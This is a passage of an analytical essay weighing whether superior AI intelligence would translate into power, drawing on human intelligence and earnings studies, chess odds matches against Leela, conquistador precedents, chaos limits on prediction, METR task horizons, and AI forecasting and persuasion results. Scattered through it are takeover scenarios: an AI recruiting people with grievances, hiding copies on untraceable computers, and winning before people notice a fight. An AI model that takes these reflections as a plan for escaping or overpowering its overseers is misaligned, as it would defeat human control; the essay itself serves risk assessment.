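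Other routes to a loss of control need fewer of these premises. Gradual disempowerment, for example, doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Bales points out that many systems with modest goals could together take as much as one system with a boundless goal, just as locusts can strip a field though each eats little.

The theorems help to explain why an agent that satisfied the first two premises might also satisfy the third, but they can't show that developers will build such an agent. Premise 2 is about what training produces, and researchers can study it in existing systems. Premises 3 and 5 are partly linked, since a system that judges its chances well will make a serious attempt only if it is likely to win. Whether it would win depends on how far superior ability can overcome an opponent's greater resources, which can't be determined from a proof about a single agent choosing between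 options with no opponent.

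## What the human evidence says about intelligence and power

Writers who expect superintelligent AI to become powerful usually start from the fact that humans dominate the other apes, which are less intelligent. Doubters such as Patel, who gives Trump and Stalin as examples, start from comparisons among humans, where the people with the highest pay and positions are on average only moderately more intelligent than everyone else.

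### Humans and other apes

About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise by chance to the lineage that led to humans. Campanella (2024), writing for the opinion site Project Syndicate, notes that the two species still share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the prospect that AI might put humans in the position gorillas are in now. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that our intelligence gives us power over other species, so once we build systems with superhuman intelligence, we will have to keep power for ever over entities far more powerful than we are.

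Like Legg and Hutter, Russell ties intelligence to achieving objectives. He defines power as the ability to achieve them regardless of what others want or do. By this definition, the comparison with gorillas supports his conclusion only if humans can achieve their objectives even when opposed. They can when the opponents are gorillas, which can't stop people from felling a forest. But Carlsmith points out that human control over other species still has limits, and cities have not eliminated rats after centuries of trying.

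A rival explanation is that human power comes from language and culture. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small bands that had no control over the fate of the apes. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and human brains had not grown by then. Russell himself gives a later example, though for another purpose. World output per person rose about tenfold between 1820 and 2010, which took factories, railways, electricity, computers and many other inventions. The brain did not change comparably over those 190 years.

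The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends this explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people survive on know-how built up over generations, which no individual could work out alone. In 1861, for example, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers ate nardoo, a local staple, but had not learned to prepare it safely. Carlsmith cites Henrich when he says that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

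A contributor to the forum discussion *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* argues that people have power over chimpanzees because they have guns and metal cages, which many people developed through trial and error. The contributor suggests that a chimpanzee might be intelligent enough for every step in inventing a gun, and that chimpanzees lack only the language to pass the steps on. This is hard to believe, since some of the steps involved metalworking and chemistry that most people need years of teaching to master. The weaker claim that no one person could have taken all the steps is much more plausible.

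The two explanations predict different things about AI. If bigger brains made humans powerful, a more intelligent AI should gain power because of its intelligence, even if it starts alone and with little knowledge. If accumulated culture made humans powerful, a brilliant AI working alone would be like a brilliant person born 100,000 years ago, who might have invented a better spear but little more. The AI systems that gained power would instead be those that could draw on a large stock of knowledge, add to it and share what they added.

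The forum contributor finds the cultural explanation reassuring, because people already have language, so AI could not gain the advantage over them that language gave people over apes. Another participant replies that computers can pass on knowledge too, since a copy of Wikipedia fits in 20 gigabytes. Russell also expects every general-purpose AI to have access to all of humanity's knowledge and skills. People needed thousands of generations to build these up, while an AI trained on their writing starts with much of them, though without the workshops or the skills that people learn mainly by practice, such as judging a weld by its look and sound. So if the cultural explanation is right, a single brilliant AI is less of a threat than the gorilla problem suggests, but a large number of fairly ordinary AIs that learn from one another is a greater threat than it suggests.

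The explanations also overlap, because culture needs brains that can acquire it. Some chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, a skill the young learn by watching their elders. Archaeologists have found such stones more than 4,000 years old, and the technique has hardly changed since. This fits Bostrom's view that a slight mental advantage let humans pass on culture far better. But comparing humans with apes can't show how much each factor contributed. Brain size, language, hands and length of childhood all changed in the one lineage that led to humans, and there is no second case to check against.

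Carlsmith has other reservations about the comparison besides his mice counterexample. He notes that the most powerful human actors are groups with technology, such as countries and companies, and he thinks warnings about "more intelligent agents" may mislead by leaving this out. AI systems could also form groups and use technology. He gives more importance to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. He says it is a further question whether that control will be good enough.

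### Leaders, politicians and chief executives

Studies of individuals avoid some of these problems because they compare people who share a species, a language and often a country. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 independent samples from 96 sources. They found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.27 after they corrected for range restriction, which hides part of the relationship because low scorers rarely get into the groups that researchers study, such as managers. If intelligence and leadership both follow normal curves and correlate at 0.27, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will also rank higher in leadership about 59 times in 100.

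Leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their scores on written tests. People may follow colleagues who seem clever, or they may assume someone is clever because she already leads. If the first explanation is common, an AI could gain influence by seeming intelligent, whatever its actual abilities.

Researchers can study this more closely in the Nordic countries, where the armed forces tested most young men and the scores can be linked to later careers. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used Swedish records to study local politicians and members of parliament. On average, the politicians scored higher than the people they represented on both cognitive ability and leadership. The advantage remained after the researchers took family background into account, so privileged parents do not fully explain it.

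*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) examined the height at 18, cognitive ability and non-cognitive ability of nearly all male chief executives of Swedish companies. Non-cognitive ability covers traits such as persistence and emotional stability. The median head of a large company was in the top 5 percent of the population on the three measures combined. Chief executives differed most from other highly skilled professionals in their non-cognitive ability.

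Of every million men, 50,000 are in the top 5 percent, and very few of them will run a large company. In their 2014 working paper on the same data, Adams and colleagues found that these executives were in the top 0.2 percent for pay, and that their traits accounted for less than a quarter of the gap between their pay and the population's. They concluded that the traits appear to be "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top.

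The cleverest people may also not be in charge because many of them do not want the job. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest that such people may think the pressure and uncertainty are not worth the money, the news site Science Norway reports. If so, the figures show who sought power and gained it, and understate how many others could have gained it.

### The dispute over top earners

Researchers can measure money for almost a whole population, though money is a resource and not the same as power. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the conscription test. Average ability rose with wages up to about 60,000 euros a year, then levelled off at 1 standard deviation above the mean. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this corresponds to an IQ of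 about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, even though, according to Linköping University (2023), they earned twice as much as the top 2 to 3 percent.

A University of Amsterdam summary (2023) says that luck and the social environment someone was born into probably play a major role at the top. It also notes that the data cover only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

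Finland's results differ from Sweden's. In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) made the same comparison for Finland, also using earnings at ages 35 to 45. His strictest sample had 336,000 men. The Finnish curve closely resembled the Swedish one for the lower nine-tenths of earners, but then kept rising. Among the top 1 percent of earners, 29 percent scored in the highest of the army's nine bands. The Finnish data understate the highest wages, because the statistics office replaces each wage in the top 1 percent with the median of that group. This should have made the curve flatter, if anything, and Terviö could not explain why it was steeper than Sweden's.

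Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, then found the same pattern in Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men from each country. The top 1 percent of earners scored on average 1 standard deviation higher than median earners. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners. *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, connects it with the claim that the top performers in virtually any field are "extremely smart". But someone 1 standard deviation above the median scores higher than only about five people in six, close to the level at which the Swedish curve flattens. The studies differ on whether ability keeps rising within the top tenth, but in each the average top earner is bright rather than exceptional.

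All these figures describe the ability of people who earn a lot. The takeover argument depends instead on how much more people gain if they have more ability. Terviö also calculated this for Finland, and found that average earnings rose with ability at every level, more steeply near the top. A plateau like the Swedish one therefore would not show that extra intelligence had stopped raising earnings.

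### What a modest correlation means at the top

A simple model shows why the most powerful people need not be the most intelligent, even if intelligence helps a good deal. Suppose that power and intelligence are both normally distributed and correlate at 0.3, slightly above the correlation Judge and colleagues found between intelligence and leadership. Only about 1 person in 32,000 would then be at least 4 standard deviations above average in power.

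Expected intelligence = 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above average

Expected IQ = 100 + (1.2 × 15) = 118

About one person in eight has an IQ of at least 118, which would be the average among people with this much power. Individuals vary widely around that average, and about 1 in 10 people in this group would be less intelligent than the average person. A critic who looked at the group could easily conclude that intelligence had little to do with its members' success.

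The same model looks very different from the other direction.

| IQ | Chance of being at least 4 standard deviations above average in power |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 in 73,000 |
| 130 | About 1 in 5,500 |
| 160 | About 1 in 600 |

A person with an IQ of 160 is about 120 times as likely to reach that level as a person of average intelligence. But only one in 600 people with that IQ does, and they are so rare that they make up a tiny share of those who reach it. Patel's examples of rulers are therefore to be expected even if intelligence greatly improves people's chances.

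The model also fits the earnings data fairly well. On a normal curve, the top 1 percent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.3, the top 1 percent of earners would be about 0.8 standard deviations above average in intelligence, a little below what the Nordic researchers found. Average ability would also climb faster near the top even if the correlation were constant, because the 98th and 99th percentiles of a normal curve are about ten times as far apart as the 50th and 51st. The steeper curve at the top in Finland and Norway therefore doesn't by itself mean that intelligence matters more among top earners.

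### Individuals and nations

In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones argues that intelligence matters far more to nations than to individuals. A country's average test score is a strong guide to its prosperity, but a person's own score is only a modest guide to her income. He thinks people with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate more readily and support better economic policies, and that much of the benefit goes to those around them.

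Averaging explains part of this contrast. If each person's income depends a little on intelligence and mostly on luck, the luck averages out over millions of people. National averages of intelligence and income could then correlate almost perfectly, even if intelligence did no more for a nation than for the individuals in it. Jones's case therefore depends on the gain in income per IQ point, which he estimates is several times larger between countries than within them.

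The national scores are a weak basis for that estimate. Many come from a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who used small or unrepresentative samples for some countries and filled gaps with figures from neighbouring ones. The psychologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found a considerably higher average than Lynn had. Schooling, nutrition and health also raise test scores, and rich countries can spend more on all three, so prosperity may be causing the high scores.

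If Jones is even partly right, though, tests of a single AI system would understate what many such systems could do together. The cultural explanation of human dominance implies the same and does not depend on the national scores.

### How far the evidence extends to AI

These studies cover only the narrow range of human intelligence. If the model with a correlation of 0.3 held beyond that range, a mind 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be expected to be 6 standard deviations above average in power, a level that about 8 of the world's 8 billion people would reach. That prediction is unreliable because there are no data anywhere near that point, and the relationship could flatten or steepen long before it. It also may not make sense to place an AI on this scale. Russell thinks a single scale of intelligence is "completely inapplicable" to machines because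 their abilities are so uneven.

The forum contributor gives a reason to expect the relationship to flatten. People often lack the information to predict how an important decision will turn out, so a much more intelligent agent might only raise its chance of success from 45 to 48 percent. That is a fair point about a single decision, but small advantages add up over many. An agent that must win most of 101 separate contests succeeds about 16 percent of the time with a 45 percent chance in each, and about 34 percent of the time with a 48 percent chance.

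People also compete mainly with others of similar intelligence, so money, looks and luck matter more to the outcome. Another participant in the discussion compares a superintelligent AI among people to Einstein learning chess by playing five-year-olds. He might lose the first few games, but soon he would win every time. The comparison works for chess because both players start with the same pieces, but it is less informative about a contest in which the five-year-olds own the board and can end the game.

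Everyone in the studies also had one body and one working life. Even a brilliant lawyer can take on only so many cases. An AI that could run as thousands of copies would not have that limit, so the human correlations may understate how much power intelligence could bring it. They may also overstate it, because every man who took the conscription test could already own property, sign contracts and stand for office. The studies measured what intelligence adds for people who have those rights, and an AI system may not have them.

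None of these correlations proves that intelligence causes success. As Terviö notes, the earnings can't have caused the scores, because the men took the tests years before the researchers measured their earnings. But something else could have influenced both. Wealthy parents, for example, can pay for good schools and also introduce their children to employers.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

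Public health programmes offer one way to test whether intelligence helps people gain power. Severe iodine deficiency in pregnancy harms children's mental development, and countries that added iodine to salt often reached some regions before others. If intelligence does help, the regions that benefited first should later have produced more than their usual share of legislators and senior executives. Researchers would have to allow for other benefits of better health, such as greater energy.

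Close elections could show what intelligence adds once someone has power. When a candidate with a high test score narrowly wins or loses against one with a low score, the result is partly chance. Researchers could compare towns where the high scorer won with towns where the low scorer won, and see which mayors got more of their programmes through with the same legal powers. A large difference in favour of the high scorers would support the view that intelligence lets people do more with the power they have. Finding no difference would suggest that the office matters much more than the person in it.

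Researchers could use AI systems to run an experiment that nobody could run on apes. They could give a difficult engineering problem to one very capable model working alone, and to a group of weaker models that share notes and pass them on to their successors. Both would get the same total computing time, and their training data would not contain the solution. If the single model stayed ahead, the result would favour the explanation based on individual brainpower. If the group started behind but overtook it as the notes accumulated, the result would favour the explanation based on culture.

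## How far skill can make up for a lack of resources

An AI system that tried to take control would probably start with far fewer resources than the people opposing it, so its ability would have to make up the difference. Chess offers an unusually exact measure of how far skill can do this, because a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without some of her own pieces. Ratings put both players on one scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games, with a draw worth half a point. International masters are usually rated about 2400, grandmasters must have reached 2500 at some point, and the best engines are rated about 3500.

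### Chess with missing pieces

Early evidence from chess favoured the side with more pieces. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster Smerdon describes beating the engine Komodo 5–1 in 2020, when it started each game without a knight. Even a casual player can win with a larger head start. The blogger titotal, who estimates their own rating at about 1100, reports in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that they beat Stockfish 14 in nine games out of ten when it had no queen, and in about half when it had no bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

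titotal was answering the AI safety communicator Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. An amateur can beat a grandmaster, titotal replies, given an extra queen, and there will always be some imbalance of resources that no intelligence can overcome.

That is a fair reply, but Stockfish was a poor test of where the limit lies, because its developers built it for games that start with all the pieces. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have since trained neural networks for odds games and put the bots on the website Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results at rook odds in the table below, and its *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) gives the result of the match with Aleksandr Lenderman. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home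 computers, reported the other results in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The times show the minutes each human player had for the whole game, plus the seconds added for every move. Leela usually moved within a second or two.

| Leela starts without | Time | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster (2473) | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
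| A knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 club players and masters (average 2166) | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| A rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 (average 2714) | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| A queen | 1 min | Players above 3000 on Lichess's own one-minute scale, which runs far above the official one | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |

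People had badly underestimated how far skill could make up for missing pieces in chess. An EA Forum essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, valued a pawn at about 200 rating points and calculated that an engine rated 3500 would play like someone rated 1500 without its queen. By late 2025, a person had to be nearly an international master to break even in blitz (games of a few minutes) against the engine Leela playing without its queen. Top players misjudged this too. Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match 14–2 when Leela played without a knight. He expected a missing rook to make more of a difference than it did, and he then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

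The results also depend heavily on how long people have to think. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but like one rated 2321 in slow games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Its rating was more than 100 points lower when players had one extra second per move, though by then they had also had some practice. The rook games were still hard to win in slow play. Nobody in Jerusalem won one with a computer-rated accuracy below 97 percent, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent.

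### Skill at exploiting mistakes

General strength at chess does not explain Leela's improvement. In March 2024, a version with an ordinary network lost 7–3 at knight odds to the grandmaster David Navara. That December, a version with a specialized network beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, 9.5–4.5 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025).

More calculation could even make the bot worse. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested Leela at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With the standard search method, Leela won 35 percent of games when it examined 800 positions per move but only 25 percent when it examined 20,000. The standard method simulates an opponent who finds good replies, so a deep search rates every move as losing. Kaufman explains that the engine then picks the move that would hold out longest against a perfect player, instead of one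 that a human might answer wrongly. Joshi's method stops refining the opponent's replies after a set amount of search, so the simulated opponent keeps making mistakes. This change raised the win rate to 58 percent at 800 positions and 82 percent at 20,000.

In chess, a side with fewer pieces wins by steering the game towards positions where the other side makes mistakes. The side with more pieces can respond by simplifying the game. At queen odds, where one player starts without a queen, the other has 39 points of material against 30 by the usual values, a 30 percent advantage. If each side exchanges its knights and bishops, the count becomes 27 against 18, a 50 percent advantage. People facing a hostile AI system might similarly gain more from slowing events down and cutting it off from complicated systems than from trying to outthink it, though this would be hard in a conflict as fast as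 blitz chess.

### Why chess favours skill

Chess favors skill more than most real conflicts do. The rules never change, so neither player can introduce a new kind of piece mid-game. Both players see the whole board, so Leela never has to send out scouts or wait for measurements. No third party can join the side that is ahead.

The opponent also can't stop the match by attacking the computer. Kaufman's figures for the knight-odds bot leave out three games that it lost when the machine crashed or restarted, and an earlier count leaves out one forfeited because of a Windows update. Leaving these games out is sensible when measuring chess skill, but in a real conflict people would try hard to cause such failures.

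The handicaps are also mild. Without its queen, Leela still has 77 percent as much material as its opponent, whereas an AI that had just escaped from its developer might have far less than one percent of the resources that governments and companies control.

titotal accepts that other differences favour the more intelligent side, including secrets, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies. A commenter on the experiment adds that a capable AI would not let people find out there was a fight until it had already secured victory. This is a serious objection, since a player who doesn't know a game has started won't use her extra queen. But secrecy also limits what the AI can gather, and a betrayal could just as easily expose it as help it.

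### Small forces that conquered large states

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues from the European conquests of the sixteenth century that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly. These conquests involved secrets and alliances, and nobody enforced any rules. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa and Malacca for Portugal in 1510 and 1511, each time with no more than about 2,000 men. Kokotajlo thinks they succeeded because they had better, but not vastly better, technology and were experienced and cunning in war and diplomacy. By his argument, an AI might need only a moderate lead and a very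 small share of the world's resources to take over.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall disputes the idea that a handful of Spaniards defeated empires. He attributes much of the Spanish success to disease, divisions among the native peoples, and steel weapons. Fewer than 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, while estimates of their native allies run as high as 200,000. Many of these allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. Smallpox had reached the capital the year before and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. In Peru, Pizarro arrived just after a civil war over the succession, which an epidemic had probably set off by killing the previous emperor. Restall also objects that the conquest took far longer than the famous dates suggest, with the last independent Maya kingdom holding out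 until 1697.

Disease doesn't explain Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. His case therefore supports Kokotajlo's argument best. But he too had local help, from a privateer called Timoji who urged him to attack Goa, and he mostly seized ports that his ships could supply and defend.

Kokotajlo's defenders can reply that winning allies is a skill. Cortés learned through his interpreter, Malintzin, which peoples resented Aztec rule, and he used that knowledge well. An AI could similarly look for people with grievances, and it wouldn't need an interpreter. This is a good reply, but it means the outcome depends on whether enough people would rather back the AI than each other.

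The comparison also makes small forces look more capable than they were, because Cortés and Afonso each survived a defeat and had a distant kingdom behind him that his enemies couldn't reach. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and he lost hundreds of men, but he recovered because Tlaxcala took him in and more Spaniards arrived by sea. Afonso lost Goa within months of first taking it, and came back with a larger fleet. An AI whose first attempt failed might have no safe place to recover, unless it had already copied itself to computers that people couldn't find.

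The best-known expeditions by small, better-equipped forces are the ones that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose weapons and background were similar to those of the successful leaders, led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico alive. An estimate of how often such forces win has to count expeditions like his as well.

### Limits on prediction and speed

Some things are impossible however well a system thinks. In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, so forecasts soon become worthless. Heninger and Johnson give the example of weather in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. After about 10 days, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

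Better measurements help surprisingly little. If an error doubles at a steady rate, a forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(L / e)

where d is the time the error takes to double, e is the error at the start, and L is the error at which the forecast becomes useless. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the error in a weather forecast doubles once a day.

| Starting error, as a share of the useless level | Useful forecast |
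|---|---|
| One thousandth | 10 days |
| One two-thousandth | 11 days |
| One millionth | 20 days |
| One billionth | 30 days |

In this example, instruments twice as accurate extend the forecast by one day, and instruments a thousand times as accurate extend it by 10 days. Heninger and Johnson note that the most precise measurement ever made, of the electron's magnetism, is accurate to nine significant digits. If someone could measure every part of the atmosphere that well, the forecast would last about a month. Nobody could extend it indefinitely, because quantum physics sets a minimum to the uncertainty.

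Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely. But a manipulator rarely needs that precision. A fraudster who writes to a million people doesn't have to know which of them will reply. Chaos also limits both sides equally, and an agent can often do without a long forecast by preparing for several outcomes and correcting its course, as a ship's captain carries storm sails without knowing next month's weather. Heninger and Johnson still expect that performance well above the human level is possible at many tasks. Their argument counts mainly against scenarios in which an AI wins by working out a long chain of events in advance.

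The time needed for experiments and construction is another limit. Suppose a project takes two years, one of thinking and one of waiting for tests and building equipment. A mind 10,000 times faster than a person, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible, would finish the thinking in under an hour, but the project would still take about a year, half the original time. The mind could save more time by running tests in parallel in existing laboratories, if it could get access to them.

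### Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman combine these limits to argue against predictions of an AI takeover. They reason that the further ahead one tries to predict, the more uncertainty outweighs any advantage in processing information. AI should therefore have its greatest lead in short-term tasks with quick feedback, such as writing a piece of code and checking that it runs, and a much smaller lead in running a company or a country for a decade.

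Barak and Edelman argue that people can use AI for short-term tasks and check the results. An AI with long-term goals of its own would then have to compete with people who have short-term AI to help them. Its only advantage over them would be in long-term planning, where AI's lead over humans is smallest. Barak and Edelman do not claim that AI is safe in other respects.

However, a hostile system may not need a long-range plan. If it wins slightly more of each month's contests than its rivals, it can accumulate money and influence without predicting anything ten years ahead. People might also be unable to trust their own short-term systems, and gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it.

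The other weak point is the assumption that AI will remain best at short tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was released four months after Barak and Edelman's essay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. That is a more than 270-fold increase in about three years.

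A plan that took one person five years of full-time work would require about 10,000 hours, a little over nine doublings from 16 hours. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while Bengio and colleagues report about seven months since 2019. If progress continued at the faster rate, AI would reach 10,000 hours in a little over two years. At the slower rate, it would take about five and a half years.

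Such a projection goes far beyond the data. Unlike a five-year political campaign, METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a definite answer and no opponent. A 50% success rate is also too low for a plan with many stages. If a plan had ten stages that each succeeded half the time, and it couldn't recover from a failure, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

Barak and Edelman's argument therefore partly holds. As they predicted, models still do worse on longer tasks, but the length at which models start to fail has risen from minutes to days. METR's results don't test their more basic claim, that the world itself limits the value of planning far ahead. Forecasting tournaments come closer to testing it, since their questions are about events whose outcomes nobody can look up.

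### Contests that would settle more

Better evidence would come from contests with unequal resources in settings more open-ended than chess. Researchers could simulate an economy with dozens of companies, some run by people with good AI tools and one by a more capable model that starts with a tenth of their money. Players could form alliances, lie, break contracts and invent products the designers had not thought of. The richer players could also agree to freeze the model's accounts, and inventions would take time to build.

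Researchers could vary the starting money to find the share at which the model wins half its contests, just as Leela's games show this break-even point for missing pieces. They could then repeat the experiment with better models. If each new model broke even with a much smaller share than the last, that would support people who expect ability to overcome almost any shortage of resources. If the share stopped falling at, say, a twentieth, that would support titotal's view that some imbalances are too large to overcome.

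Lengthening the contest from a simulated month to a simulated decade would test Barak and Edelman's view. They should expect the model's advantage to shrink, while someone who thinks small gains compound should expect it to grow. The researchers would also have to count first attempts separately, because people who lost control of AI might not get a second attempt. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a player who beat the knight-odds bot with a prepared opening after a good deal of trial and error.

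## Whether AI capabilities have turned into influence

AI systems now forecast events, argue with voters, write software and run small businesses, so researchers can measure how much these capabilities affect people, firms and science. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that such measurements can test. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both predictions fit their view that tools and institutions, not intelligence, are the main source of power.

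Succeeding at a task shows that an AI has a capability, but doesn't by itself give the AI influence. An accurate forecast has no effect if nobody reads it, and if a hedge fund trades on it, the profit goes to the fund rather than the AI.

### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus holds a cup every season in which people and AI systems give probabilities for about fifty events, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In June 2025 the best AI system came 25th. By September a system from the startup Mantic was eighth out of 549, according to press coverage quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still more accurate than AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

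An AI system won the forecasting cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions looked no more than four months ahead.

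ForecastBench provides better evidence about the best human forecasters. It compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. One ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

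Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, disputes the importance of this. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the questions are unlike the novel geopolitical problems its clients bring. It also suspects that AI systems may be copying the market. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. This second objection is serious, because a system that repeats the market price gets credit for the traders' work.

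In May 2026 oliviahelens wrote that events were already proving both predictions wrong. Her claim was premature for forecasting, because by her own figures superforecasters still led by about 20 percent. But she also cited a projection that AI would catch up by mid-2027, and on ForecastBench it probably caught up a year earlier than that.

Read strictly, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has survived so far. Matching human forecasters doesn't count as outperforming them, one cup of about fifty questions leaves plenty of room for luck, and nobody has tested AI against well-equipped teams on geopolitical questions alone. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen describes the cup results as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". But he also says he now thinks AI is close to human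 performance, which he didn't think a year earlier.

The condition about automated tools is becoming harder to apply, because top human forecasters already use AI for research. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Such a team might beat AI alone for years. But oliviahelens points out that Garry Kasparov was still making this claim about human-computer chess teams in 2017, when in her view the human partner had been useless since about 2013.

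Much also depends on what counts as *meaningfully* outperforming someone. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

Expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

An advantage that looks negligible in a forecasting tournament could be worth a lot of money in a market. Suppose an event's true probability is 70 percent. A perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and someone who says 60 percent expects 0.22, so even the best possible AI would beat the weaker forecaster by only 0.01. But if a contract that pays a dollar when the event happens sells for 60 cents, a trader who knows the true probability makes an average profit of 10 cents, or about 17 percent.

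Some developers have made money from such advantages. Theo Summer, a cofounder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. This result alone is weak evidence of skill. A person making fair bets has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing as well, but if a million people made such bets, as many as 18 might succeed by luck. Summer's background in forecasting makes luck a less likely explanation, though his company did not finish in the cup's top five.

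The cup and ForecastBench results show capability, while the trading profits show power for the deployer, because the money went to Summer. Preseen's other cofounder says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts. Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios of how regulation might develop. These buyers decide what to do with a forecast unless they let the AI act on its own predictions.

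### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled persuaders, with four experiments, 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

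The 56 human debaters, who included four world champions, had good reason to try hard. They voted on which issues everyone would argue about and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best could win £1,000, and each also earned a bonus that depended on how persuasive they were relative to AI. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

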